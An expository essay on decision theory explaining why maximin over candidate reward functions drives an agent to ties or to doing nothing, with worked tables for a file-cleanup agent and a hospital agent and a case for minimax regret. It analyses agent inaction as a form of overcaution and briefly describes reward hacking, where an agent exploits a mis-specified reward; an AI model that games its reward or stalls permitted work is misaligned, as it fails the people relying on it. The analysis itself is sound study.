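# Why maximin over candidate reward functions leads to inaction or indifference

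## Choosing an action when the true reward function is unknown

Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Statisticians, economists and engineers mostly use it when they are unsure of the facts, but an agent can also use it when it is unsure of its goals. The agent then holds several candidates for the reward function it ought to maximise, scores every option under each candidate, and judges each option by its lowest score. This is cautious, but it works badly when every option is a disaster under some candidate, because the rule then tends either to rank all the options equal or to recommend doing nothing.

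A reward function assigns a real number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), these numbers express what the designer of an AI system prefers. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its behaviour earns, the program usually receives these numbers step by step. The value of a policy (a complete rule for what to do in each situation) is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. An option can be a single act or a whole policy. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) treats even a long plan, with all its contingencies, as one decision.

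### Why the designer ends up with a set

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons why it is hard to write down the right reward function. People know what they like but can rarely put an exact figure on how much they like it. The function needs a figure for every action in every situation, which may require an enormous number of judgements. People also easily confuse how good a situation is in itself with how useful it is for reaching other good situations. Another difficulty is that a single number has to balance competing goals. In an example from *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, a hand-written reward gets a humanoid robot to reach a box but not to deliver it.

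When the written reward function differs from the intended one, a capable agent follows the written one. This is called reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward. Marklund and colleagues think that human preferences are too complex to codify and that an agent therefore always optimises a proxy in practice.

A designer who cannot write the right reward function may still rule out many wrong ones. Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower bound on each reward, then ask yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for a given action in a given situation is at least *b*. Each answer tightens one bound. Watching what a person does can also rule out functions, assuming the person acts sensibly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) builds its reward as a weighted sum of terms and uses questions about preferences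 to shrink the region of acceptable weights. These methods typically stop while many functions are still consistent with everything the person has revealed.

Each surviving function gives a number to every option and is a *reward hypothesis*, meaning a candidate for the true reward function. The *admitted set* contains all the reward hypotheses that the agent treats as possible, with no probabilities attached. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a designer who could spell out their own preferences given enough time but does not yet know what the finished specification would be, and it models that uncertainty with a probability distribution. An admitted set instead suits a designer who can say which functions are possible but has no good basis for saying how likely each one is.

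### Maximin, regret and the null action

Write r(a) for the value of option a under reward hypothesis r. *Maximin* finds the lowest value of each option across the admitted set and picks the option for which that lowest value is highest:

maxₐ minᵣ r(a)

*Regret* compares an option with what the agent could have had. Under one hypothesis, it is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option chosen:

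Regret(a, r) = maxₓ r(x) − r(a)

It is zero if the agent chose the best option for that hypothesis, and it is never negative. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret across the admitted set is smallest:

minₐ maxᵣ Regret(a, r)

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses this definition with policies as the options, for a finite list of decision problems that have the same situations and actions but may have different rewards.

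A payoff table in Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* illustrates the two rules. The payoffs are in dollars, and the chooser has no idea which scenario will occur. Sniedovich calculates the lowest payoffs, and the regrets can be calculated from the same table.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
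| Option 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Option 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Maximin picks option 1, which never pays less than $4. Minimax regret picks option 3, whose payoff is never more than $4 below the best available in the scenario. Manski (2026) says in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although the rules agree only in special cases.

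An agent that averages over a prior assigns each hypothesis a probability and picks the option with the highest expected value, so a very unlikely hypothesis usually has little influence. Under maximin and minimax regret, any hypothesis in the admitted set can determine the choice by itself, however unlikely it is, while hypotheses outside the set have no influence.

The last basic term is the *null action*, the option that counts as doing nothing, such as shutting down, staying in place or keeping the status quo. The world keeps changing after an agent takes it. Marklund and colleagues give the environment separate dynamics for the case in which nobody deploys the agent, and call the resulting value the baseline. In their example of a coding agent for an energy grid, if the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps the value the grid has under its current human managers.

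The null action scores zero in some problems but not in all. In one of Savage's tables, a person can accept an even bet, and win or lose one unit, or decline it and get zero whatever happens. Such a fixed result from doing nothing is unusual. If a doctor declines to treat a patient, for example, the outcome depends on the illness.

### What carries over from decision theory

Abraham Wald proposed the worst-case rule for statistics in 1939 and developed its full theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), according to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011). Wald spoke of minimising the largest loss, which is maximin with the signs reversed. Minimax regret goes back to Savage's review of Wald's book, *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Wald's rule seemed too pessimistic to Savage, so he measured each act against the best act for the true state. He called this difference "loss"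 because "regret" seemed too emotional.

Both were thinking about unknown facts, which decision theorists call *states of nature*, rather than unknown reward functions. In Savage's standard illustration, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the problem is a table with three rows for the actions and two columns for the states. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the general form, which consists of a set of actions, a set of states, and a welfare function that assigns a number to each action-state pair.

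A decision table keeps the same form when its columns represent reward hypotheses instead of states of nature. Theorems about which row maximin picks don't depend on what the columns represent, so what Wald, Savage and their successors proved about such tables also holds for reward hypotheses. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012) make this substitution explicitly in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*. In their formulas, the unknown is a user's utility function, which the system knows only to be in some feasible set, and regret and minimax regret keep their usual form.

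Reward hypotheses differ from the states of the cook's egg in an important way, because the values themselves change from column to column and nothing fixes a common zero or unit across them. The cook does not know the state of the egg, but values a five-egg omelette the same in both columns. Manski's framework likewise has a single welfare function, which expresses the decision maker's values. Even when Savage tried treating the columns as members of a group who disagree, he assumed that they all shared one utility function and differed only about probabilities.

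Adding 10 to every value in a reward hypothesis, or multiplying every value by 3, doesn't change how it ranks the options or gambles among them. The new function represents the same preferences, so preferences alone cannot determine where zero lies or how large one unit is.

The choice of action can depend on both the zero point and the unit of each reward function. Suppose the five columns of Sniedovich's table were reward hypotheses instead of scenarios measured in dollars. Adding 10 to everything in columns 4 and 5 changes no preference under any hypothesis, but it raises the lowest value of option 2 from 1 to 7, and maximin now picks option 2, which it had ranked last. Adding a constant to a whole column doesn't affect regret, because the constant cancels in the subtraction, but changing the unit does. If the original columns 4 and 5 are divided by 10, the largest regret of option 2 falls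 from 7 to 0.7, and minimax regret picks option 2 as well.

A designer can impose a common zero by choosing a *reference point*, an option or outcome that gets the value zero under every hypothesis. The designer has to choose a common unit separately. Dollar amounts already share a zero and a unit, but for reward hypotheses someone has to choose both and justify the choices.

### Three options and three hypotheses

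Suppose a software agent's owner has asked it to "sort out" a shared company drive. The agent can do nothing, follow Plan A and delete every duplicate file and every superseded draft, or follow Plan B and delete the exact duplicates but leave the drafts alone. It knows all the relevant facts about the drive but is unsure what the owner cares about, and has narrowed this down to three reward hypotheses.

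Under r1 the owner wants a tidy drive. Plan A delivers one and plan B gets part of the way.

Under r2, the owner wants a complete record of how each document came about. Plan A destroys most of that record. Plan B damages it slightly, because the duplicates it removes show which teams kept copies of which documents.

Under r3, the owner cares only about confidentiality. Last year someone put a folder of medical records on the drive, and strangers downloaded it. The agent can't undo that, and the state of the other files doesn't matter under r3.

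| | r1: tidiness | r2: a full record | r3: confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Plan A | 10 | −4 | −100 |
| Plan B | 4 | −1 | −100 |

All three hypotheses assign zero to the reference point, an untouched drive from which nobody ever leaked anything. That outcome is no longer available. The null action also scores zero under r1 and r2, where the leak does not matter, but it scores −100 under r3. The table also assumes that one point means the same amount of good or harm in each column, which is a stipulation for the reasons above.

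Manski reports that decision theorists agree on one principle, which is to reject an option if another is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. This principle rules out none of the three options here, because plan A is best under r1, the null action is best under r2, and plan B beats the null action under r1 and plan A under r2. The agent therefore needs a further rule to choose among them, and maximin and minimax regret treat this table differently.

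The third column is a *shared disaster*, a hypothesis under which every option, including the null action, is equally terrible. An admitted set can also contain *separate disasters*, where each option is terrible under a different hypothesis, but another option would have been fine under that hypothesis. For example, a hospital agent might be unable to rule out one hypothesis under which operating is unforgivable and another under which not operating is. In both cases, no option is safe under every admitted hypothesis. A decision rule may then rank all the options equally, which is called *indifference* and gives the agent no guidance. Or it may favour the null action, even though that can also be terrible under an admitted hypothesis.

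## How worst-case utility ends in a tie or in doing nothing

Maximin ranks all three options for the shared drive equally, because each has its lowest value, −100, under r3, the confidentiality hypothesis. How well each option would serve the owner under r1 or r2 makes no difference.

### When one hypothesis ties every option

The same thing happens in any table where one hypothesis, r\*, gives every option the lowest value in the table, L. Each option's worst value is then L, because r\* gives it L and no value in the table is lower. Since all the worst values are equal, every option is a maximin choice.

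*Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023) states this condition for deciding from a sample of patients whether to give a treatment. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and everyone in the population might get 0 with or without the treatment. Every treatment rule therefore has a worst case of 0, even one that ignores the sample or does the opposite of what the sample suggests.

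A small difference in worst-case scores is enough to break a tie of this kind. Suppose plan B also deleted an old link to the leaked folder, and this added 0.1 to its score under r3. Plan B would then score −99.9 under r3 and win, even if plan A were worth a million under both r1 and r2, because the rule compares these two plans only by their r3 scores.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) illustrate this with a smaller table in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. One act yields 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, while another yields 1 and 10. Maximin prefers the second act, giving up 10 in the second state to gain 1 in the first. If the first state can only yield 0 or 1 and the second always yields at least 10, maximin compares the acts by the first state alone. In a shared disaster, the options do equally badly in the state maximin uses to compare them,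 so it ranks them equally.

### Measuring from the null action

One might object that r3 charges the agent with a leak that it did not cause and cannot undo. A designer who agrees can count only the difference the agent makes, by subtracting the null action's value from every entry in the same column. The table then looks like this:

| | r1: tidiness | r2: a full record | r3: confidentiality | Lowest value |
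|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | 10 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Plan B | 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The only change is that each entry in the r3 column is 100 higher. Maximin now recommends doing nothing. Adding a constant to a column doesn't change the preferences it represents, so the result went from indifference to inaction even though the possible preferences stayed the same.

The general result takes only a few lines to prove. Write n for the null action, and define the gain of option a under hypothesis r as

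g(a, r) = r(a) − r(n)

The null action has a gain of zero under every hypothesis, so its worst gain is zero. If the admitted set is finite, the lowest gain of any other option is one of the gains in its row. That lowest gain is above zero exactly when all the gains in the row are above zero:

minᵣ g(a, r) > 0 if and only if r(a) > r(n) for every r in the admitted set

An option therefore beats the null action only if it is strictly better under every hypothesis. This is the *unanimity condition*. If even one hypothesis ranks the option below the null action, the null action wins. If no hypothesis ranks it below but at least one ranks it equal, the two tie. (An infinite set is slightly stricter. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all positive, but there is no positive amount that the agent is sure to gain, so the option only ties.)

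This condition doesn't depend on the size of the gains. Plan A's loss of 4 under r2 would rule it out even if it were worth ten million under r1. The condition doesn't depend on the unit of each hypothesis either, because multiplying a column by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any gain. A common unit matters only when several options meet the condition and the agent has to choose between them.

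Subtracting the null action's value doesn't remove the influence of r3. Since r3 now gives every option zero, no option's lowest gain can be above zero, so maximin never prefers any option to doing nothing. If the agent learned that r2 was false, all three options would have a lowest gain of 0 and the agent would be indifferent again, although plan A is best under r1 and ties with the others under r3. Choosing plan A would require more than maximin, such as a rule that rejects any option if another is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one.

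The same subtraction appears in research on replacing a policy that is already in use. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) looks for the policy with the highest worst-case gain over the current one. The current policy's gain over itself is zero, so the selected policy does at least as well under every model considered. The uncertainty in that paper is about how the environment responds to actions rather than about the rewards.

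Petrik and colleagues contrast their approach with a standard test that requires the new policy's worst return to be at least as high as the current policy's best return, even if the two returns come from different models. In the original three-option table, the value of doing nothing ranges from −100 to 0, so doing nothing would fail this test when compared with itself.

If the null action has the same value under every hypothesis, subtracting it shifts every column by the same amount, so the maximin choice stays the same. Likewise, Petrik and colleagues prove that in their problem, maximising the worst-case gain becomes ordinary maximin when they know exactly how the environment responds to the current policy.

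Maximin can lead to either a tie or inaction when econometricians use it to compare a new policy with the status quo. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) note that the maximin rule may be unique if the welfare of the status quo is known, for example if it is zero. In their running example, that rule keeps the status quo regardless of the data. If the welfare of both policies is unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, then typically every rule is maximin.

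### Why the zero point decides the answer

The proof of the unanimity condition works for any option n, not only for doing nothing, so any option the designer makes the reference point becomes equally hard to beat. The next table gives the lowest value of each option on the shared drive under four reference points.

| Reference point | Do nothing | Plan A | Plan B | Maximin recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
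| A drive that never leaked | −100 | −100 | −100 | No option over another |
| Do nothing | 0 | −4 | −1 | Do nothing |
| Plan A | −10 | 0 | −6 | Plan A |
| Plan B | −4 | −3 | 0 | Plan B |

All four rows have the same owner, options and three hypotheses. With plan A as the reference point, a maximin agent deletes every superseded draft, because leaving them alone has a value of −10 under r1. This hardly seems cautious. Maximin favours whichever option has value zero under every hypothesis, so it looks cautious only if that option is cautious.

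*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the same argument for two actions. In its method, a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer meant. The robot describes each action by a list of features, φ, and values it by the sum of those features weighted by w. Because it is unsure of the weights, it samples several plausible sets and chooses the action whose lowest value across them is highest.

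Suppose the robot has two actions with features φ₁ and φ₂. Subtracting φ₂ from both doesn't change which action is better under any given weights w. The second action is then worth zero under every w, and the first is worth w·(φ₁ − φ₂), so the robot will choose the second unless the first is better under every sampled w. Subtracting φ₁ instead would give the first action the same advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this clearly undesirable, because the zero of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary.

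They conclude that a reward has to be compared with something, and they consider three candidates:

- The robot's initial state can have the value zero under all weights. When the reward estimates vary a lot, the robot then stays where it is, or tries to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is desirable, and others have defended inaction for similar reasons.
- The average features of the robot's behaviour in training can have the value zero. A very uncertain robot then tries to reproduce what it would have done in training.
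- The comparison can be with all the paths the robot could take, through a term that roughly measures how much reward is available under each set of weights. The robot then looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under all of them.

Equally uncertain robots would thus stand still or carry on as in training, depending on the reference point.

The problem arises when the designer adds a constant to the reward under some hypotheses but not others. Adding the same constant under every hypothesis is harmless because it shifts all the worst values by the same amount. The problem also doesn't arise for an agent with a single reward function. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that adding a constant to a known reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

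Welfare economics distinguishes comparisons of *level* from comparisons of *unit*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Comparing levels means judging whether one person is at least as well off in one situation as another person is in another. Comparing units means judging how large one person's gain is relative to another's. If each person's welfare scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, neither comparison is meaningful.

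Reward hypotheses can take the place of the people. Maximin has to establish that −100 under r3 is lower than −4 under r2, which requires comparing levels across hypotheses, and preferences don't supply that comparison. An agent that averages over the hypotheses needs only comparable units. If it gives r3 a probability of 1%, adding 100 to every value in the r3 column raises the expected value of every option by 1 and leaves their order unchanged.

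Defenders of maximin in welfare economics can explain what makes levels comparable between people. John Rawls, who wanted society to favour the worst-off, compared people's shares of primary goods, such as income, rather than their utilities. And since both people exist, one of them may really be hungrier than the other. But two hypotheses about the same owner are rival descriptions of one person, and at most one is true, so it is much less clear what fact would make −100 under one worse than −4 under the other.

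The axioms behind maximin do not settle the matter either. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studies decision rules through the axioms they satisfy, and Puppe and Schlag build on Milnor's later list of axioms for maximin. Of these axioms, only Symmetry compares payoffs across columns. It requires that preferences among acts don't change when the columns are relabelled, which constrains preferences only if the same payoffs can occur in different columns.

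Suppose payoffs can only be 0 or 1 in bad states and 10, 20 or 25 in good states. Puppe and Schlag show that a rule that ignores the bad states and applies maximin to the good ones then also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms. They prove that maximin is again the only permitted rule if the payoff ranges overlap enough and the rule satisfies one further axiom.

On the drive, everything the agent can still achieve is far worse under r3 than under r1 or r2. If only these achievable payoffs count as possible, the axioms don't require the agent to base its choice on r3. An agent that ignored r3 would compare lowest values of 0, −4 and −1, and would do nothing. The axioms therefore allow either the tie or inaction.

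### When the admitted set contains opposites

Some admitted sets guarantee that no option beats the null action. Suppose the set contains a hypothesis v and its opposite, −v, both measured from the null action. For any option a, v(a) and −v(a) cannot both be positive, so every option fails the unanimity condition. If v(a) is not zero, maximin ranks a strictly below the null action, because either v or −v gives it a negative value. Only the signs matter, so replacing −v with a thousandth of −v has the same effect.

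Coin flips and more complicated policies don't help, because the argument applies to anything that has a value under v. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the related point that no policy can optimise both a generic reward function and its inverse.

Observing behaviour isn't enough to keep such pairs out of the admitted set. An owner who spends every Friday tidying the drive presumably doesn't hate tidiness, but that inference assumes that the owner acts sensibly. Call any rule that takes a reward function and returns a way of behaving a planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that for every reward function and every way of behaving, some planner returns that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof needs only a planner that returns the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

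The Friday tidying therefore fits both an owner who likes tidiness and pursues it well and an owner who hates tidiness and gets everything exactly backwards. Excluding the second owner requires assuming some degree of competence. That assumption is reasonable for most people, so an agent that learns from behaviour need not end up with a complete set of opposites.

Candidate reward functions more often give a feature opposite weights because the designer never considered it. In the main example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer expects a robot to cross only grass and dirt, and writes a reward function for those terrains. The robot later comes across lava. The training environment contained no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. Both positive and negative weights therefore remain possible, and the robot can't tell whether lava is very good or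 very bad.

The robot can still act, because it can go round the lava. A path without lava has the same value whatever the weight on lava is, so uncertainty about that weight rules out only the options that involve lava. The robot would also go round something unfamiliar and good, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. Doing nothing becomes the only safe choice when every other option changes some feature whose weight could have either sign. This is quite likely for an agent that reorganises a company's files, since almost any change affects something that nobody asked the owner about.

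Bounds on rewards can have the same effect. Regan and Boutilier observe that maximin generally leads to conservative policies because it optimises against the worst rewards that the bounds allow. Suppose the agent knows only that plan B is worth between −1 and 4 more than doing nothing. Maximin rejects plan B because some reward function within those bounds makes it worse than doing nothing. Asking the owner a question can change this only if the answer raises the lower bound above zero, so learning that the upper bound is 400 rather than 4 would not help.

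The way the agent calculates its worst case can also, in effect, add a hypothesis that was not among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two methods. One finds the worst weights for a whole path, and the other finds the worst weights separately at each step and adds up the results. For example, a two-step plan might gain 3 and then lose 1 under one hypothesis, and lose 1 and then gain 3 under another. Its total gain is 2 under both, so it satisfies the unanimity condition. But the step-by-step method combines the loss from each hypothesis and gives the plan a total of −2, so the agent does nothing.

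### Shared disasters and separate disasters

Two tables can have the same worst values even when the agent should choose very differently in each. In the hospital agent's first case, reward depends on relieving pain under one hypothesis, and only on the patient having been admitted without consent under the other. No decision about the operation can change that admission.

| Shared disaster | Relief of pain | Consent at admission | Lowest value |
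|---|---|---|---|
| Don't operate | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Operate | 10 | −100 | −100 |

The second case is the earlier one, with the patient's deepest convictions either forbidding the operation or demanding it.

| Separate disasters | Operating is unforgivable | Not operating is unforgivable | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't operate | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Operate | −100 | 0 | −100 |

Maximin ties the options in both tables. The tie in the first is easy to break, because operating is better under one hypothesis and the two options are equally bad under the other. In the second, each option avoids a disaster that the other would cause. Asking the patient would raise the worst value in that table from −100 to 0, because the agent could then act on the answer. No answer can improve the worst value in the first table, because the worst outcome has already happened.

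If utility is measured as the gain over the null action, not operating scores 0 under both hypotheses. With a shared disaster, operating scores 10 and 0, so the worst gains still tie. With separate disasters, operating scores −100 and +100, so the agent does not operate. These two gains are exact opposites, as in the case of v and −v. The subtraction also hides the fact that not operating is as terrible under the second hypothesis as operating is under the first.

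Under each hypothesis, the value of a coin flip between two options is the average of their values. Flipping a coin cannot break the tie in a shared disaster, since any average of −100 and −100 is −100. On the original scale of the separate-disasters table, a fair coin gives −50 under both hypotheses, so maximin prefers it to either option. Measured from the null action, the same coin gives −50 under one hypothesis and +50 under the other, so maximin prefers doing nothing. Whether maximin recommends tossing the coin therefore also depends on the reference point.

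A coin flip between two actions can sometimes do better than the null action, even when the null action is the reference point. Suppose the hospital agent can recommend surgery or a drug, and surgery is better for the patient under one hypothesis while the drug is better under the other.

| Gain over doing nothing | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
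| Surgery | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| Drug | −4 | 10 | −4 |
| Fair coin: surgery or drug | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Neither treatment beats doing nothing under both hypotheses, but the coin flip gains 3 under each, so it satisfies the unanimity condition. In a similar example from Petrik and colleagues, each of two changes gains 1 under one model and nothing under the other. Neither change guarantees an improvement over the current policy, but choosing between them at random guarantees an average gain of 1/2. They use the example to show that the relative loss from considering only policies without randomness can be arbitrarily large.

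By the minimax theorem of game theory, when there are finitely many options and hypotheses, no random mixture of options beats the null action if and only if the hypotheses can be given weights, adding up to 1, under which no option has a positive average gain. If the admitted set contains v and −v, half the weight on each is enough. In the shared-disaster case, all the weight can go on the disaster hypothesis. In the driving example, even without r3, no mixture of plans A and B would beat the null action, because both plans lose under r2. Some mixture of the hospital agent's two treatments does beat it, because under any weighting at least one treatment has a positive average gain.

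Grand-Clément notes that randomising may also be hard to explain in a field such as healthcare, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. Another problem arises if the agent reconsiders after the toss. The gain of 3 applies to the policy of tossing the coin and acting on the result. If the coin comes up for surgery and the agent then applies maximin again, it will do nothing, because surgery has a worst gain of −4 and the null action has a worst gain of 0.

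## The case for comparing regrets instead

Under r3, the confidentiality hypothesis, the shared drive is a disaster whatever the agent does, and maximin lets that disaster decide between plans that have no effect on it. Supporters of minimax regret think that the agent should ask how much its own choice could cost the owner. Subtracting each value from the best value in its column gives the regrets:

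| | r1: tidiness | r2: a full record | r3: confidentiality | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Plan B | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Minimax regret picks plan A. If the owner wanted a full record, plan A scores 4 points less than leaving the drive alone, but if they wanted a tidy drive, doing nothing scores 10 points less than plan A. Maximin, measured from the null action, counts those 10 points as a bonus that the agent may safely forgo, whereas regret counts them as a loss.

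If the agent may randomise, it can do better still. The best mixture chooses plan A with probability 5/9 and plan B with probability 4/9, and never chooses the null action. Its expected regret is 8/3 under both r1 and r2.

The answer still depends on assuming that a point means the same in each column. If a point under r2 counted three times as much as a point under r1, plan A's largest regret would be 12 and the agent would pick plan B. Among the three unmixed options, doing nothing would win only if a point under r2 counted more than ten times as much.

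### Why the leak drops out

Nobody can undo the leak, so every option scores −100 under r3. That is also the best available value, so every option has zero regret under r3. Regret is never negative, so a column of zeros can't raise the largest regret in any row. Deleting r3 from the table would leave the last column unchanged at 10, 4 and 6.

The leak lowers every value in the r3 column by 100, and a constant c added to a whole column cancels out of the regret:

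maxₓ [r(x) + c] − [r(a) + c] = maxₓ r(x) − r(a)

Changing the reference point only adds a constant to each column, which doesn't change the regrets. Minimax regret therefore picks plan A with all four reference points, while maximin gave a different answer for each.

Savage gives an example in which the constant is a tax. Someone has three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and must guess the denomination of the odd one out. A wrong guess costs 8, and inspecting one coin first costs 1. The person also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. No guess changes the tax or the bonus, so both drop out of the regret. Judged by regret, the best plan is to inspect a coin at random and guess the opposite denomination. That guess is wrong one time in three, so the expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, compared with 4 for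 guessing by a fair coin toss without inspecting. Under maximin on income, the person would guess "penny" without inspecting, because the tax makes the penny case the worst one and paying to inspect would make it worse still.

Under minimax regret, one terrible hypothesis can't tie all the options as it can under maximin. For any hypothesis r, the best option under r has zero regret under r, so r can't give every option the same positive regret, however low its values are. (With infinitely many options there may be no best one, but some options then have regret as close to zero as one likes.) All the options can tie at a positive largest regret only if at least two hypotheses favour different options.

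Comparing regrets helps even if the options aren't exactly equal under r3. Under any hypothesis, no regret can exceed the gap between the best and worst options, so a hypothesis can influence the choice only as far as the choice matters under it. Deleting the old link to the leaked folder, worth 0.1 under r3, was enough to make maximin switch to plan B. Under minimax regret, it adds 0.1 to the r3 regrets of the other two options, but the largest regrets stay at 10, 4 and 6, so plan A still wins.

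Manski (2025) points out in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that the two rules agree when the best attainable value is the same in every column. Regret is then a fixed number minus the value, so the option with the best worst-case value also has the smallest worst-case regret. According to Savage, the problems that Wald regarded as typical had this property, because the best act always had a value of zero. Savage thought that measuring from the best act was Wald's own idea until Wald told him otherwise.

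### A penalty only where a better choice existed

Regan and Boutilier argue that an agent should compare policies only under the same reward function. Minimax regret penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have earned more under it, whereas maximin can reject a policy for its low value under one function even if no other policy could have done better there.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar argument about an imaginary opponent called "nature". The agent chooses a policy, and nature, without seeing it, chooses a probability distribution over the decision problems the agent might face. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If nature aims to minimise the agent's expected reward and its choice is unrestricted, it can pick problems in which every reward is zero. Every policy then earns zero, so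 the worst case gives the agent no reason to choose one policy over another.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore make nature maximise regret. Nature now gains nothing from a problem in which all rewards are zero, because every policy is optimal there and regret is zero. It instead chooses problems in which the agent's policy does much worse than the best one, which are the problems the agent should prepare for. Their theorems assume that the agent knows the reward function and is unsure how the environment works, but the objection applies directly to an admitted set with a hypothesis like r3.

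Minimax regret is appealing because it limits how far from optimal the agent's choice can be. Regan and Boutilier note that if a policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy does better by more than δ under any admitted reward function. Manski describes such a policy as uniformly near optimal and considers this desirable. A maximin value of −100 gives no comparable assurance, since the agent could have chosen well in a terrible situation or badly in a good one.

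Savage imagined someone using this guarantee to answer a friend who recommends another act on a broker's tip. The chooser can reply that their own choice can lose them at most a known, small amount, while the friend's act might lose many times as much. This reply is convincing only if the amount really is small. Savage thought it often is when evidence is easy to gather, because a plan that gathers evidence first can keep the largest regret small even when a lot is at stake. He did not recommend the rule for every problem, and in the preface to the 1972 edition of his book he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

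Minimax regret also weighs both kinds of mistake in proportion to their size. Manski considers a planner who can give some people a new treatment and the rest the existing one. Suppose the planner knows only that the average benefit of switching lies between −l and u, where l and u are both positive. Minimax regret then gives the new treatment to a share u/(l + u) of the people, a formula that Montiel Olea and colleagues trace to Manski's earlier work. If l is 4 and u is 10, as in the comparison of plan A with doing nothing, the share is 5/7. Maximin with the existing treatment as the reference point gives a share of zero, and would even if l were 0.01.

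Regret is harder to calculate than the maximin value. A maximin agent can plan one step at a time, assuming the worst rewards at each step. Regan and Boutilier say that this doesn't seem workable for regret, because it would let an opponent change the reward function from step to step. They instead compute the regret of the whole plan under one consistent reward function, which requires solving a series of larger optimisation problems.

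### Evidence that cannot change the maximin choice

The best-known complaint about maximin is that it can lead someone to act as if completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they could collect. Savage made this complaint in his 1951 review of Wald's book, where he called the rule "ultra-pessimistic". Manski quotes the passage in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* and adds that Savage emphasised that minimax regret doesn't share this pessimism.

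Savage's book illustrates the charge with a ladder that may be dangerously defective. The owner can either use it or throw it away and buy another.

| | Defective | Sound | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Use the old one | −10 | 1 | −10 | 9 |

Under both rules, the owner should replace the ladder if these two acts are the only options and no test is available. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the ladder is sound or defective. The owner could use the ladder if it passes and replace it if it fails. This plan has an expected value of −1.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.8 if it is sound. Its lower value, −1.9, is worse than the −1 from replacing the ladder, so under maximin the owner should replace it without looking at the test result.

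The regrets of the plan are 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. Minimax regret therefore recommends following the test, which has a largest regret of 0.9. (Without the test, the best the owner could do is use the ladder with probability 2/11, for a largest regret of about 1.64.)

Under maximin, testing the ladder never ranks above buying a new one, however accurate the test is. If the ladder is defective, nothing the owner does can be worth more than −1, and buying a new ladder guarantees −1. Any chance of using a defective ladder makes the worst case worse than that. Even if the test never passes a defective ladder, the worst case of testing only equals that of buying a new one.

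In the ladder example, one might sympathise with maximin, since a fall is serious. Savage's other example, which he takes from Hodges and Lehmann, has no such excuse. Someone watches n tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, p, is unknown, and then names a number q between 0 and 1. If the next toss is heads, they pay (1 − q)², and if it is tails, they pay q². The expected payment is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

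The second term doesn't depend on q and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the coin is fair. Naming 1/2 gives a loss of exactly 1/4 whatever p is, and no other rule can guarantee a loss that low. A forecaster using maximin therefore names 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row.

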